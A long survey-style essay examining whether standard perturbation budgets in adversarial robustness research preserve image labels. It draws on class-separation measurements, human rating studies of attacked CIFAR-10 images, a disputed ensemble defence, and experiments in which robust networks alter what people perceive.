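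The problem persists in MNIST because researchers still use the budget of 0.3. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training methods, reports MNIST results at 0.1 and 0.3. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), researchers generally judge such methods by their accuracy on unaltered images and their certified accuracy. Neither measure would show whether people still agreed with the labels of the altered images.

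A smaller radius would help, but it is hard to choose one that suits every digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were easier to attack than others, so a radius that is safe for one pair may be too large for another.

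## Whether the distance between classes in a dataset shows that a radius is safe

Measuring the distance between classes in a dataset looks like a way to find a safe radius without asking people to label altered pictures. If even the closest cat and dog in a collection are much farther apart than epsilon, a permitted change to the cat seems too small to produce a dog. This is the strongest argument that the usual values of epsilon are small enough, and the measurements behind it come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020).

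Researchers were investigating why robust networks tend to do worse than ordinary networks on unaltered images. One possible reason was that the classes lie too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust.

### How far apart the closest images are

For each training image and each test image, Yang and colleagues searched the training set for the closest image with a different label, using the L-infinity distance. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet).

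| Images | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Budget in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few images. The team removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images because two were the same picture with different labels (1 and 5) and one was very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pictures that each appear twice with different labels (cat and dog), and two noisy ones. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would have been zero in both datasets. They report no exclusions for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

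The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 is 54 brightness levels, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8. Most images are much farther than this from any other class, and the average distance to the nearest other class is 0.479.

Much of that distance has little to do with class. Yang and colleagues measured it again after giving the images random labels. On CIFAR-10 the minimum fell to 0.125, but the average hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. A typical image is therefore about as far from the nearest image of another class as from the nearest image in a random nine-tenths of the dataset. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest of 3,072 differences, which is rarely small for unrelated photographs.

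### Why separated classes allow a perfect score

A dataset is r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues prove that such a dataset always has a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The classifier assigns each image to the class of the nearest image in the dataset.

Take a cat photograph x and any altered version z within ε of it, where ε is less than r:

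1. Since x is a cat, z is at most ε from the nearest cat.
2. Every image of another class is at least 2r from x.
3. Going from x to such an image by way of z can't be shorter than going directly, so z is at least 2r − ε from it.
4. Because ε is less than r, 2r − ε is greater than ε. The nearest class is "cat", and the classifier gives the right answer.

For CIFAR-10, with 2r = 0.212 and ε = 0.031, every image in the ball around a cat image is at most 0.031 from that image and at least 0.181 from any image of another class in the dataset.

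To check that a neural network could do the same, Yang and colleagues trained one with access to the test images. It reached 100.00% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 99.99% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.031. Without access to the test images, the best network in their comparison had a robust accuracy of 52.32%. They concluded that training methods caused the gap, and that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that they do conflict, using an invented two-class problem, but its classes overlap, so Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

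A proof that a good classifier exists doesn't show how to find one. The classifier in the proof uses every member of each class, including images that nobody has collected. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested a version that uses only the training images. It seems to have misclassified 81.77% of CIFAR-10 test images and 21.08% of MNIST digits. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but they discuss them as error rates in the text.) Many test images were closer to a training image of another class than to any from their own class. Park and colleagues infer that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixels, but the failure of one simple classifier doesn't show that all classifiers must fail.

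### Where the balls meet

The same measurement shows when a radius is too large. In the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, no pixel value differs by more than 54 levels out of 255. An image halfway between them, rounded to whole levels, differs from each by at most 27 levels, so it lies in the balls of radius 27/255 (about 0.106) around both. A classifier can give this image only one label, so at this radius or above, no classifier can give every image in each ball the label of the image at its centre.

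Epsilon-balls assume that every image in a ball has the same class as the image at its center. When the balls around two photographs from different classes meet, the picture halfway between them lies in both, and any label a person gives it will be wrong for at least one of the photographs. A budget of 27/255 is certain to break the assumption for at least one CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST, the balls around the closest pair of images from different classes meet at about 0.369, so the budget of 0.4 used to certify digit classifiers is already too large for that pair.

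A single pair of overlapping balls from different classes barely affects a score based on thousands of images. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal calculated how the minimum error of any classifier grows with the radius. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and found every pair of images from different classes whose balls overlapped. They then selected as many of these pairs as possible without using any image twice. Under attack, any classifier must misclassify at least one image in each selected pair, so 200 pairs among the 4,000 images would mean an error of at least 5%.

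*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) found the classes so well separated under L-infinity that its calculation was largely uninformative. Under L2, it found that some error in a two-class problem becomes unavoidable only when the budget reaches about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is eight times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

With more than two classes, more than two balls can overlap at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one image from each of three classes. If the balls overlap only two at a time, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If all three balls contain the same picture and the images are equally common, the best possible accuracy is a third.

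### Altered digits that are not in the dataset

These calculations don't measure what people see in an altered picture. In MNIST, the closest two images from different classes are 0.737 apart. Balls of the usual radius, 0.3, would meet only if that distance were 0.6 or less, so the classes are separated, and by the theorem some classifier keeps every original label throughout the balls. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits within that radius, people gave at least 14 of them a different label.

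The two results are compatible because the measurement covers only pictures in the dataset. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so two different digits nearly always have a pixel that is close to black in one and close to white in the other. MNIST does not contain an 8 redrawn in greys so that people read it as a 3. If it did, and the picture were labelled 3, the smallest distance between classes would drop from 0.737 to 0.3 or less, and the theorem would no longer cover budgets above 0.15.

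The classifier in the proof would get the redrawn digit wrong. Suppose we build the classifier from the training digits and the original 8. The redrawn digit is at most 0.3 from that 8. Every test digit, including the original 8, is at least 0.812 from any training digit of another class, so the redrawn digit is at least 0.512 from the nearest 3, and the classifier labels it an 8.

The distance between classes in a dataset gives an upper bound on the smallest change that can alter an image's class, but justifying a budget requires a lower bound. If the nearest dataset image of another class is 0.212 away, a change of 0.212 is enough to change the class, since it can produce that image. A much smaller change might also be enough, by producing an image that isn't in the dataset, and the distances between dataset images can't rule this out.

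Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They write that some dogs may look like cats, but that standard datasets are clean and mostly lack such pictures, and they expect these cases to be too rare to affect test-set results. That is reasonable for photographs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can create such pictures deliberately. Pydi and Jog, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), warn that a large perturbation budget may cause unavoidable errors on the full range of possible images even if it causes none on a sample.

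At 8/255, the balls around differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images don't overlap, so contradictory labels in the training data can't explain a network's low robust accuracy.

### Choosing a budget from the separation

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used half the smallest distance between classes as a test radius, which is 27/255 for CIFAR-10. They took the radius from the data so that nobody would have to decide which changes are imperceptible. They tested random noise instead of attacks. Their score is the change in accuracy when they add the noise, divided by the accuracy without it. They interpret any loss of accuracy as avoidable, because the balls of different classes don't overlap below this radius.

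An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 59.3%, a relative drop of 35%. A network trained with noise of up to 0.07 was less accurate to begin with, but its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.3%.

Siedel and colleagues did not find the sudden drop in accuracy that might appear at the radius if it marked a real boundary. The ordinary network's accuracy was 76.7% with noise of up to 0.07, 59.3% at 0.106 and 37.5% at 0.15. This isn't surprising, since the radius depends on a single pair of photographs and random noise is very unlikely to move one towards the other. The radius was also a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. The best accuracy on unaltered images came from training with noise of 0.01, about a tenth of the radius, although the improvement over ordinary training was too small to be statistically reliable.

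A radius based on the closest pair also depends heavily on the dataset. Adding images can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. For CIFAR-100, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes, Park and colleagues measured a smallest distance between classes of 0.067, or about 17/255. At a radius of 8/255, the balls around the closest pair just avoid overlapping, but at 9/255 they would overlap. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found no standard way to measure separation.

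Calling a dataset "separated" means little unless the distance between its classes is given. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that eight were fully separated, while the other five contained nearly identical items with different labels. Its summary counts a dataset as separated even at a radius r of 0.00001, which would be useless as an attacker's budget.

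*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) takes almost the opposite approach by choosing budgets at which classes collide. If the budget is too small, the attacker has no effect, and if it is too large, the best possible model always gives the most common label. The paper calculates the highest accuracy any model could achieve at each budget and picks three budgets, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the range. This makes comparisons between training methods more informative, but it doesn't test whether people would keep the original labels.

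Other researchers have set limits by looking at attacked images. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) limits its tests to 30/255, on the grounds that people would no longer recognise the class of a CIFAR-10 image beyond that. This is close to 27/255, but probably by coincidence, since 27/255 comes from the distance between two unaltered images.

The separation argument still appears in recent theory. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites Yang and colleagues when it assumes a budget much smaller than the distance between classes. In experiments, convention and judgement still seem to determine the budget. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because earlier work did. It lowers the budget to 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST to keep the changes imperceptible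 and avoid altering the true labels.

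## CIFAR-10 images that stop matching their labels at 8/255

The distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes don't measure what people see in images altered within 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of these altered images in 2024, after training a network that set a record for robust accuracy. They wanted to know why even the best networks still failed on more than a quarter of the test images.

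### The record and the predicted plateau

Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, compared with 71.07% for the previous record holder. The new network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, mostly generated by other networks to resemble CIFAR-10. Each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because it began with a ten-step PGD attack on each image.

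RobustBench still ranked this network first of 98 defended networks in 2026. The runner-up, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore calls it the most robust network. But the operation also makes gradients less useful to an attacker, and an attack that substitutes a smoother operation when computing the gradient lowers the score to 73.10%. RobustBench uses the lower score because it ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. According to Bunzel, none of the 98 networks is newer than 2024, so someone may have reported a higher score without submitting it to RobustBench.

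To see whether more computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of the networks under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E doesn't change with the size of either. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones and is 0 for a perfect match.

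The fitted values can be checked against the record network. For its size, its 500 million images and an FID of 1.65 (the best of the generators used), the three terms are about 0.06, 0.075 and 0.56, which add up to 0.695. A separate straight-line fit converts loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

This gives 73.7%, almost exactly the measured score. The line was fitted to accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. With an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality, only the 0.56 remains, and accuracy levels off at about 84%. If the synthetic images were also perfect, E would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with perfect data, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000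 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

The plateau is a long extrapolation, since the same formulas give only about 71% for the largest network used in the fit. The straight line relating loss to accuracy also cannot hold down to zero loss, where it would give an accuracy of 126%. A more elaborate version of the scaling law puts E at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the plateau to about 87%.

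Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, but their formula supports this only for networks trained the way they studied. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would score 100% robust accuracy, but it would mislabel any image that an attack had changed to show something else.

### Three people and GPT-4

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research team to classify both the attacked and clean versions of each image. The raters worked at home or in the office over several days. For each attacked image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The clean version appeared only after they had answered, and they rated it the same way.

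GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images. It was given the ten classes and asked for a class and a confidence level, with no mention of attacks. It classified 1,160 of the 2,629 images correctly, or 44.12%. In a preliminary test on some of the images, warning it about attacks in the prompt improved its accuracy by about 5%.

The three people's accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, on average, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. To estimate how people would do on the whole attacked test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network had. The average rater got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right, so the estimate is

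(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

The 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both figures. They attribute the missing 10% or so to attacked images that no longer fit their labels, but their results suggest that the attack accounts for only part of it. Accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images (1,675 of 2,629) and 25 points higher, or about 89%, on the clean versions. The average rater therefore misclassified roughly 300 of the unperturbed photographs. If we apply the same assumption about the other 7,371 to the clean images, human accuracy comes to about 97%, and the attack lowers it by 6 or 7 points instead of nearly 10.

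CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to recognize. These 2,629 were presumably harder than average, since the network had failed on all of them. The raters also judged each clean image just after seeing its attacked version, which may have influenced their answers.

### Which images count as invalid

An attacked image is invalid if it no longer shows its original class to people, because it shows another class or nothing clear. Counting every wrong answer would not identify these images, since people sometimes misread a legible picture and sometimes guess an illegible one correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore counted an image as valid if it met either of two conditions:

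- at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, gave the original label;
- at least one person gave it with high confidence.

By this rule, 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were invalid. They call an invalid image "deceptive" when most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, which happened for 39% of the invalid images. They call the rest, which show no clear object, "ambiguous". The table shows this breakdown for the whole test set. Its last two counts are rounded because they are calculated from that percentage.

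| Attacked test images | Number | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image invalid, most people agree with the network | about 284 | 2.8% |
| Network wrong, image invalid, other | about 443 | 4.4% |

In the published deceptive examples, the network classified a cat as a bird, a bird as a deer, a deer as a bird, and a horse and another deer as dogs. The clean photographs show no sign of the new class. After the ambiguous attacks, objects looked warped or seemed to blend into the background.

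The share of deceptive images may undercount class changes. If most people saw a frog and the network answered "cat", the definition would classify the image as ambiguous, even though people had agreed on a new class.

The rule for validity is generous. If all four raters guessed at random among the ten classes with low confidence, at least two would be right about 5% of the time. If they could narrow an image down to a horse or a dog and then guessed, at least two would say "horse" 69% of the time, and the image would probably count as a valid horse. One confident answer is also enough to make an image valid, even if the other three raters confidently agree on another class. In these respects, 727 is probably an underestimate.

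But the rule ignores how people classified the clean versions, so an image that nobody could recognize before the attack counts as invalid, just like one the attack ruined. The 727 therefore probably include some photographs that were never clear, though the published results don't show how many.

By this rule, 72% of the images that fooled the network still showed their original class well enough for people to identify it, so most of its failures are genuine. Invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 points between the record and a perfect score.

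### The scores without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This leaves 9,273 images. The network's correct answers are unaffected, because it had misclassified all 727 of the removed images, so its score rises from 73.71% to

7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

The average person classified about 1,574 of the 1,902 valid images correctly. With the other 7,371 counted as correct, the human estimate rises from 90.46% to

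(7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 = 96.46%

Removing the invalid images raises both the network's accuracy and the human estimate by about 6 points, but the network's accuracy as a percentage of the human estimate only rises from 81.5% to 82.4%.

The shorter list of images would not suit every network either. AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each network it attacks, so a horse that it turned into a dog when attacking the record network might still be recognisable as a horse when it attacks another. The reverse could also happen. The record network, by construction, misclassified all 727 removed images. Another network may have classified some of them correctly, so using the same list for both would favour the record network.

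Invalid images can also get into training. Bartoldson and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a horse with the weaker ten-step attack they used in training. People might take the result for a horse, a dog or something in between, but the network is trained to classify it as a horse.

### Few raters and an untested majority

The study had only three human raters, all from the team that ran it. They knew that every image in the first step had been altered, and the web page described the task as guessing the perturbed image. A rater who saw a dog might therefore suspect that the original image showed something else. This could make the raters more or less accurate on the attacked images than people who simply named what they saw.

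The small number of raters also matters because one confident rater is enough for an image to count as valid. With more raters, at least one would be more likely to be confident about any given image, so fewer images would count as invalid under the same rule. A larger study would need a rule based on the share of people who give each label, such as the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for digits.

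Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that they had few raters, and they put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the evidence. No larger group seems to have repeated the study. The much larger bird study by Redgrave and Czajka tested only whether people noticed the changes.

The 90.46% estimate also assumes, without testing, that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the raters never saw. If people misclassified just 3% of them, the estimate would fall to about 88.3%. Some errors are likely, since the raters misclassified about 11% of the harder photographs even without perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate doesn't measure how well people would classify images perturbed specifically to fool them.

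Nobody searched those 7,371 epsilon-balls for an image that people would label differently. AutoAttack searches only for images that change the network's prediction, so the study could not have found invariance adversarial examples like the redrawn MNIST digits.

The same gap affects the 1,902 valid images. For each one, AutoAttack found a perturbation that fooled the network but left the image readable to people. Another perturbation within the same budget might have changed their answer. So 727 in 10,000 probably understates how many CIFAR-10 photographs an attacker could make people misread at 8/255, unless a large share of the 727 were unreadable before the attack.

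Some evidence suggests that CIFAR-10 networks can ignore changes that matter to people, but only for perturbations much larger than 8/255. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* reports attacked CIFAR-10 images on which the target network stayed 100% accurate, while a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for people, was right only about 49% of the time. A pilot test with five people was consistent with this result. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success rate. Whether such changes exist within 8/255 remains untested.

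### Fort's two pictures and the disputed defence

Stanislav Fort reached a similar conclusion from work on a different defence in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). He and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed the defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", the year before. It gives a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and takes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers. It combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any layer or class with unusually high scores and then takes the third-highest score for each class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

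In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and two others reported an attack that brought the defence's robust accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce it and found that the perturbations exceeded the 8/255 limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's result and allowed a further change of up to 8/255. In Fort's replication, the perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang confirmed the mistake in December, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

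The defence still did badly after the correction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its public code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset within the proper budget of 8/255. They combined a repaired attack with one that another group had developed independently.

AutoAttack left the CIFAR-10 version with a robust accuracy of 61.8%, but CrossMax and the random noise were hiding useful gradients from it. Zhang and colleagues got around this in stages:

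| Attack on the CIFAR-10 version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Perturbation computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Gradients also averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Robust accuracy was 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100 when an image was counted as broken if either group's attack succeeded. Fort tested a larger version of the defence, which draws on all 54 layers of its network, and obtained a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Both CIFAR-100 figures are well below the original 48%.

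Fort's argument about human perception doesn't depend on the defence being strong. He noticed that when an attack succeeded while staying within the allowed limit, it often seemed to change the picture for people too. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Fort argues that a robustness test should consider whether the attack altered the features people use to recognise the picture, rather than count every changed answer as a failure.

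This is much weaker evidence than the study of the record network. Fort chose the two pictures himself, reports no count of the answers, and describes no comparison group that saw the originals. A short list of classes also makes agreement easier, since someone who sees a blurry grey surface may choose "road" because nothing else on the list fits better. All four classes come from CIFAR-100, where some categories are harder to tell apart than those in CIFAR-10.

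Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful attacks made recognisable changes, such as making a cat look more like a dog, while others did not seem to. They didn't ask people to classify the results, so the number that changed class is unknown. But class changes are unlikely to explain most of the defence's failures. If 28% of its failures on CIFAR-10 were invalid, as the raters found for the record network, excluding them would raise its robust accuracy only from 10.9% to about 14.5%.

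### Whether a robust network's answer can stand in for a person's

Some of these examples raise the possibility of using robust networks instead of human raters to check whether an image still matches its label. If robust networks classify images roughly as people do, a changed prediction might suggest that the image's class has changed.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people's classifications with those of four networks trained to withstand perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet. They used an image generator, rather than perturbing photographs, to search for pictures that two of the networks confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each one.

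On pictures designed to set it against another network, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice among the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design keeps the networks' average near 50%, because whenever two networks disagree about two classes, a person must side with exactly one of them. Individual networks could still have scored higher, but none did noticeably better than the others, even though people mostly agreed among themselves.

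Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be difficult for robust networks, so these figures do not apply to ordinary photographs or to perturbations of 8/255. They show that people can readily agree on a picture that a robust network gets wrong. Researchers still need to ask people whether an attack that changes a network's answer has also changed what the picture shows.

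## Animal photographs that people see as another animal after a small change

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked 119 people to name the animals in photographs altered to change a neural network's answer. (An ANN is an artificial neural network, and a "robustified" one has had adversarial training.) People's answers hardly changed when an ordinary network guided the perturbations, but people usually named a different animal when an adversarially trained network guided them, even though the perturbations were no larger.

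### Nine animals shown for a fifth of a second

The photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, came from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Gaziv and colleagues altered the photographs with PGD under the L2 norm, using budgets from 0.1 to 50 but concentrating on those up to 30.

They ran the attack in two ways. An untargeted attack pushed the network's answer away from the original class and towards any other. A targeted attack pushed the picture towards a class chosen in advance, so a photograph of a dog produced eight altered pictures, one for each of the other animals. They took the gradients from four ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

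Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen. Nine buttons then appeared in random positions, and participants had unlimited time to choose one. Each session had 100 main trials, ten trials with unaltered photographs for comparison, ten warm-up trials, and ten trials showing a blue circle or triangle. Gaziv and colleagues used mistakes on the circles and triangles to estimate how often each person pressed a button without regard to the picture, and corrected that person's results accordingly.

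### How often people named another animal

Random noise with an L2 length of 30 barely affects how well people recognise a photograph. Gaziv and colleagues estimated this limit in a separate test and used it to define the range in which researchers had assumed people's answers were stable. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network also had very little effect, but those from the network trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original animal.

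The 90% figure alone does not show that people saw another animal. Someone guessing at random among nine buttons would miss the original class 89% of the time, so an attack that made every picture unrecognizable would produce about the same result.

The targeted attack gives better evidence. At a budget of 30, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 11%, so the attack must have done more than ruin the pictures. If everyone who failed to see the intended animal guessed among the nine choices, people saw it about 55% of the time.

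Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a randomly chosen picture of the target animal, stopping when the change reached the same length of 30. People chose the target no more often than they did for unaltered photographs. According to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the study, the median L2 distance between natural photographs is about 132, so a typical blend goes less than a quarter of the way to the other picture. The robust network can make people see a cat with a much smaller change than it would take to turn the photograph into an existing picture of a cat.

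The targeted attack also worked from other starting pictures.

| Starting picture | Share of answers naming the intended animal |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine animals from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Uniform random noise | 70% |

The high score for noise is a reason to interpret the other scores with caution. Gaziv and colleagues report that attacks starting from noise often failed to produce convincing images of some animals, yet people chose the intended label more often than when the attacks started from photographs. People may choose "fish" because of a hint of fins when the picture contains no competing animal.

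In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that much of the apparent agreement between people and networks on adversarial images came from educated guesses, which participants based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers offered. Gaziv and colleagues' participants also chose from a short list, but the ordinary network's perturbations hardly affected people who were given the same list.

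The averages also don't show how many pictures changed class. An average of 60% could mean that everyone saw six in ten pictures as another animal, or that six in ten people saw each picture that way. Some pictures had answers from only two people.

### Why adversarially trained networks find these changes

These results fit the explanation suggested by Tsipras and colleagues' two-class problem. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed by changing slight regularities that people ignore, while an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use, such as outlines. A larger budget doesn't necessarily make the ordinary network a better guide to what people see, because the attacker can keep adding to the same regularities, making the picture grainier without making it look like another animal.

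If this explanation is right, perturbations from robust networks should also work on other networks, because they change something that many good classifiers use. Gaziv and colleagues tested each attack on a second network with the same design and training but a different random starting point. Attacks computed from robust networks carried over better than those from ordinary ones.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found a similar pattern in models of the human visual cortex. Each model used a network's internal activity to predict brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The models predicted the scans about equally well, but a perturbation with an L2 length of 5 could make a prediction very wrong. Perturbations that disrupted one ordinary model often failed to disrupt another, while those made using robust models also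 disrupted other models and changed the picture in recognisable ways. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed pictures, so these results only cover the models' predictions.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated varied pictures that produce much the same response in a network, and asked people to classify them. People did better with pictures generated from a robust network than with those from an ordinary one. The changes that barely affect a robust network therefore seem closer to those that barely affect people, at least for these pictures.

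The training budget also matters. Gaziv and colleagues found that a network trained at a budget of 1 predicted what people see much less well. One trained at 10 worked well for targeted attacks, but its untargeted attacks needed longer perturbations to disrupt people's answers than those from the network trained at 3. Training at 10 may have made the network insensitive to some features that people use, as large budgets did for digit classifiers, but the experiment did not test this. Targeted attacks from networks trained against L-infinity perturbations had significantly weaker effects.

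A robust network is still an imperfect guide to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss changes that would affect people and produce others that would not. In a 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues, people mostly agreed with one another about pictures on which robust networks disagreed, which is good reason to take the second possibility seriously.

### How a length of 30 compares with benchmark budgets

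If a perturbation with an L2 length of 30 changed all 150,528 values equally, it would change each by 30/388, or 0.077, which is about 20 brightness levels. If it changes some values by less, it must change others by more, so at least one value changes by about 20/255 or more. The standard ImageNet ball allows changes of at most 4/255, which limits the L2 length to 6.1, so no perturbation of length 30 fits in it.

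The L2 budget behind the 90% and 60% figures is also unusually large. Gaziv and colleagues note on a web page displaying their pictures that studies of adversarial attacks typically use budgets of up to 3, a tenth of this one. The typical change per value is about two and a half times the 8/255 at which Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer matched their labels.

The results at 30 therefore do not show whether an attacker can make people see another animal within 4/255. For smaller perturbations, Gaziv and colleagues score each network by the first budget at which people choose the target more than 10% of the time. The network trained at 3 scores 9, the one trained at 10 scores 11, and the ordinary network never reaches the threshold. These scores seem to place the start of the effect well below 30, but their scale is unclear. The calculation covered only budgets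 from 0 to 30, divided into 100 points, yet blending scores 47 and the network trained at 1 scores 196, which can't be a budget in that range or a position among those points.

A test at an L2 length of 6.1 would be a useful next step, because that L2 ball contains the whole L-infinity ball of 4/255. If a strong search found no change of class there, that would support the benchmark budget. A change of class would be harder to interpret, because a perturbation of that length could be concentrated in a small area and change values there by far more than 4 levels. Gaziv and colleagues also made some targeted pictures under an L-infinity limit and judged by eye that the effects were comparable, but they did not report how people classified such pictures at 4/255.

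Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as a robust network trained at strength 3. Between those two strengths, many attacks change the network's answer but not a person's, and these are genuine errors by the network. If the same ratio holds for smaller perturbations, most of the failures that attacks find at 4/255 are probably genuine errors too.

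However, a ratio averaged over many pictures cannot rule out exceptions. Elsayed and colleagues show an ImageNet cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, and report that a perturbation of 8/255 made it look more like one. They did not use this cat in their experiment, so nobody measured how many people would call it a dog.

### Brief glimpses and unlimited viewing

Elsayed and colleagues allowed larger changes to each value but found much smaller effects. In their experiment, 38 people chose between two classes, such as dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns then appeared for 20 milliseconds each, to limit how long people could process the picture.

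The perturbations had an L-infinity bound of 32/255. Elsayed and colleagues computed them to fool ten networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one, and perhaps a person. They also put a layer in front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

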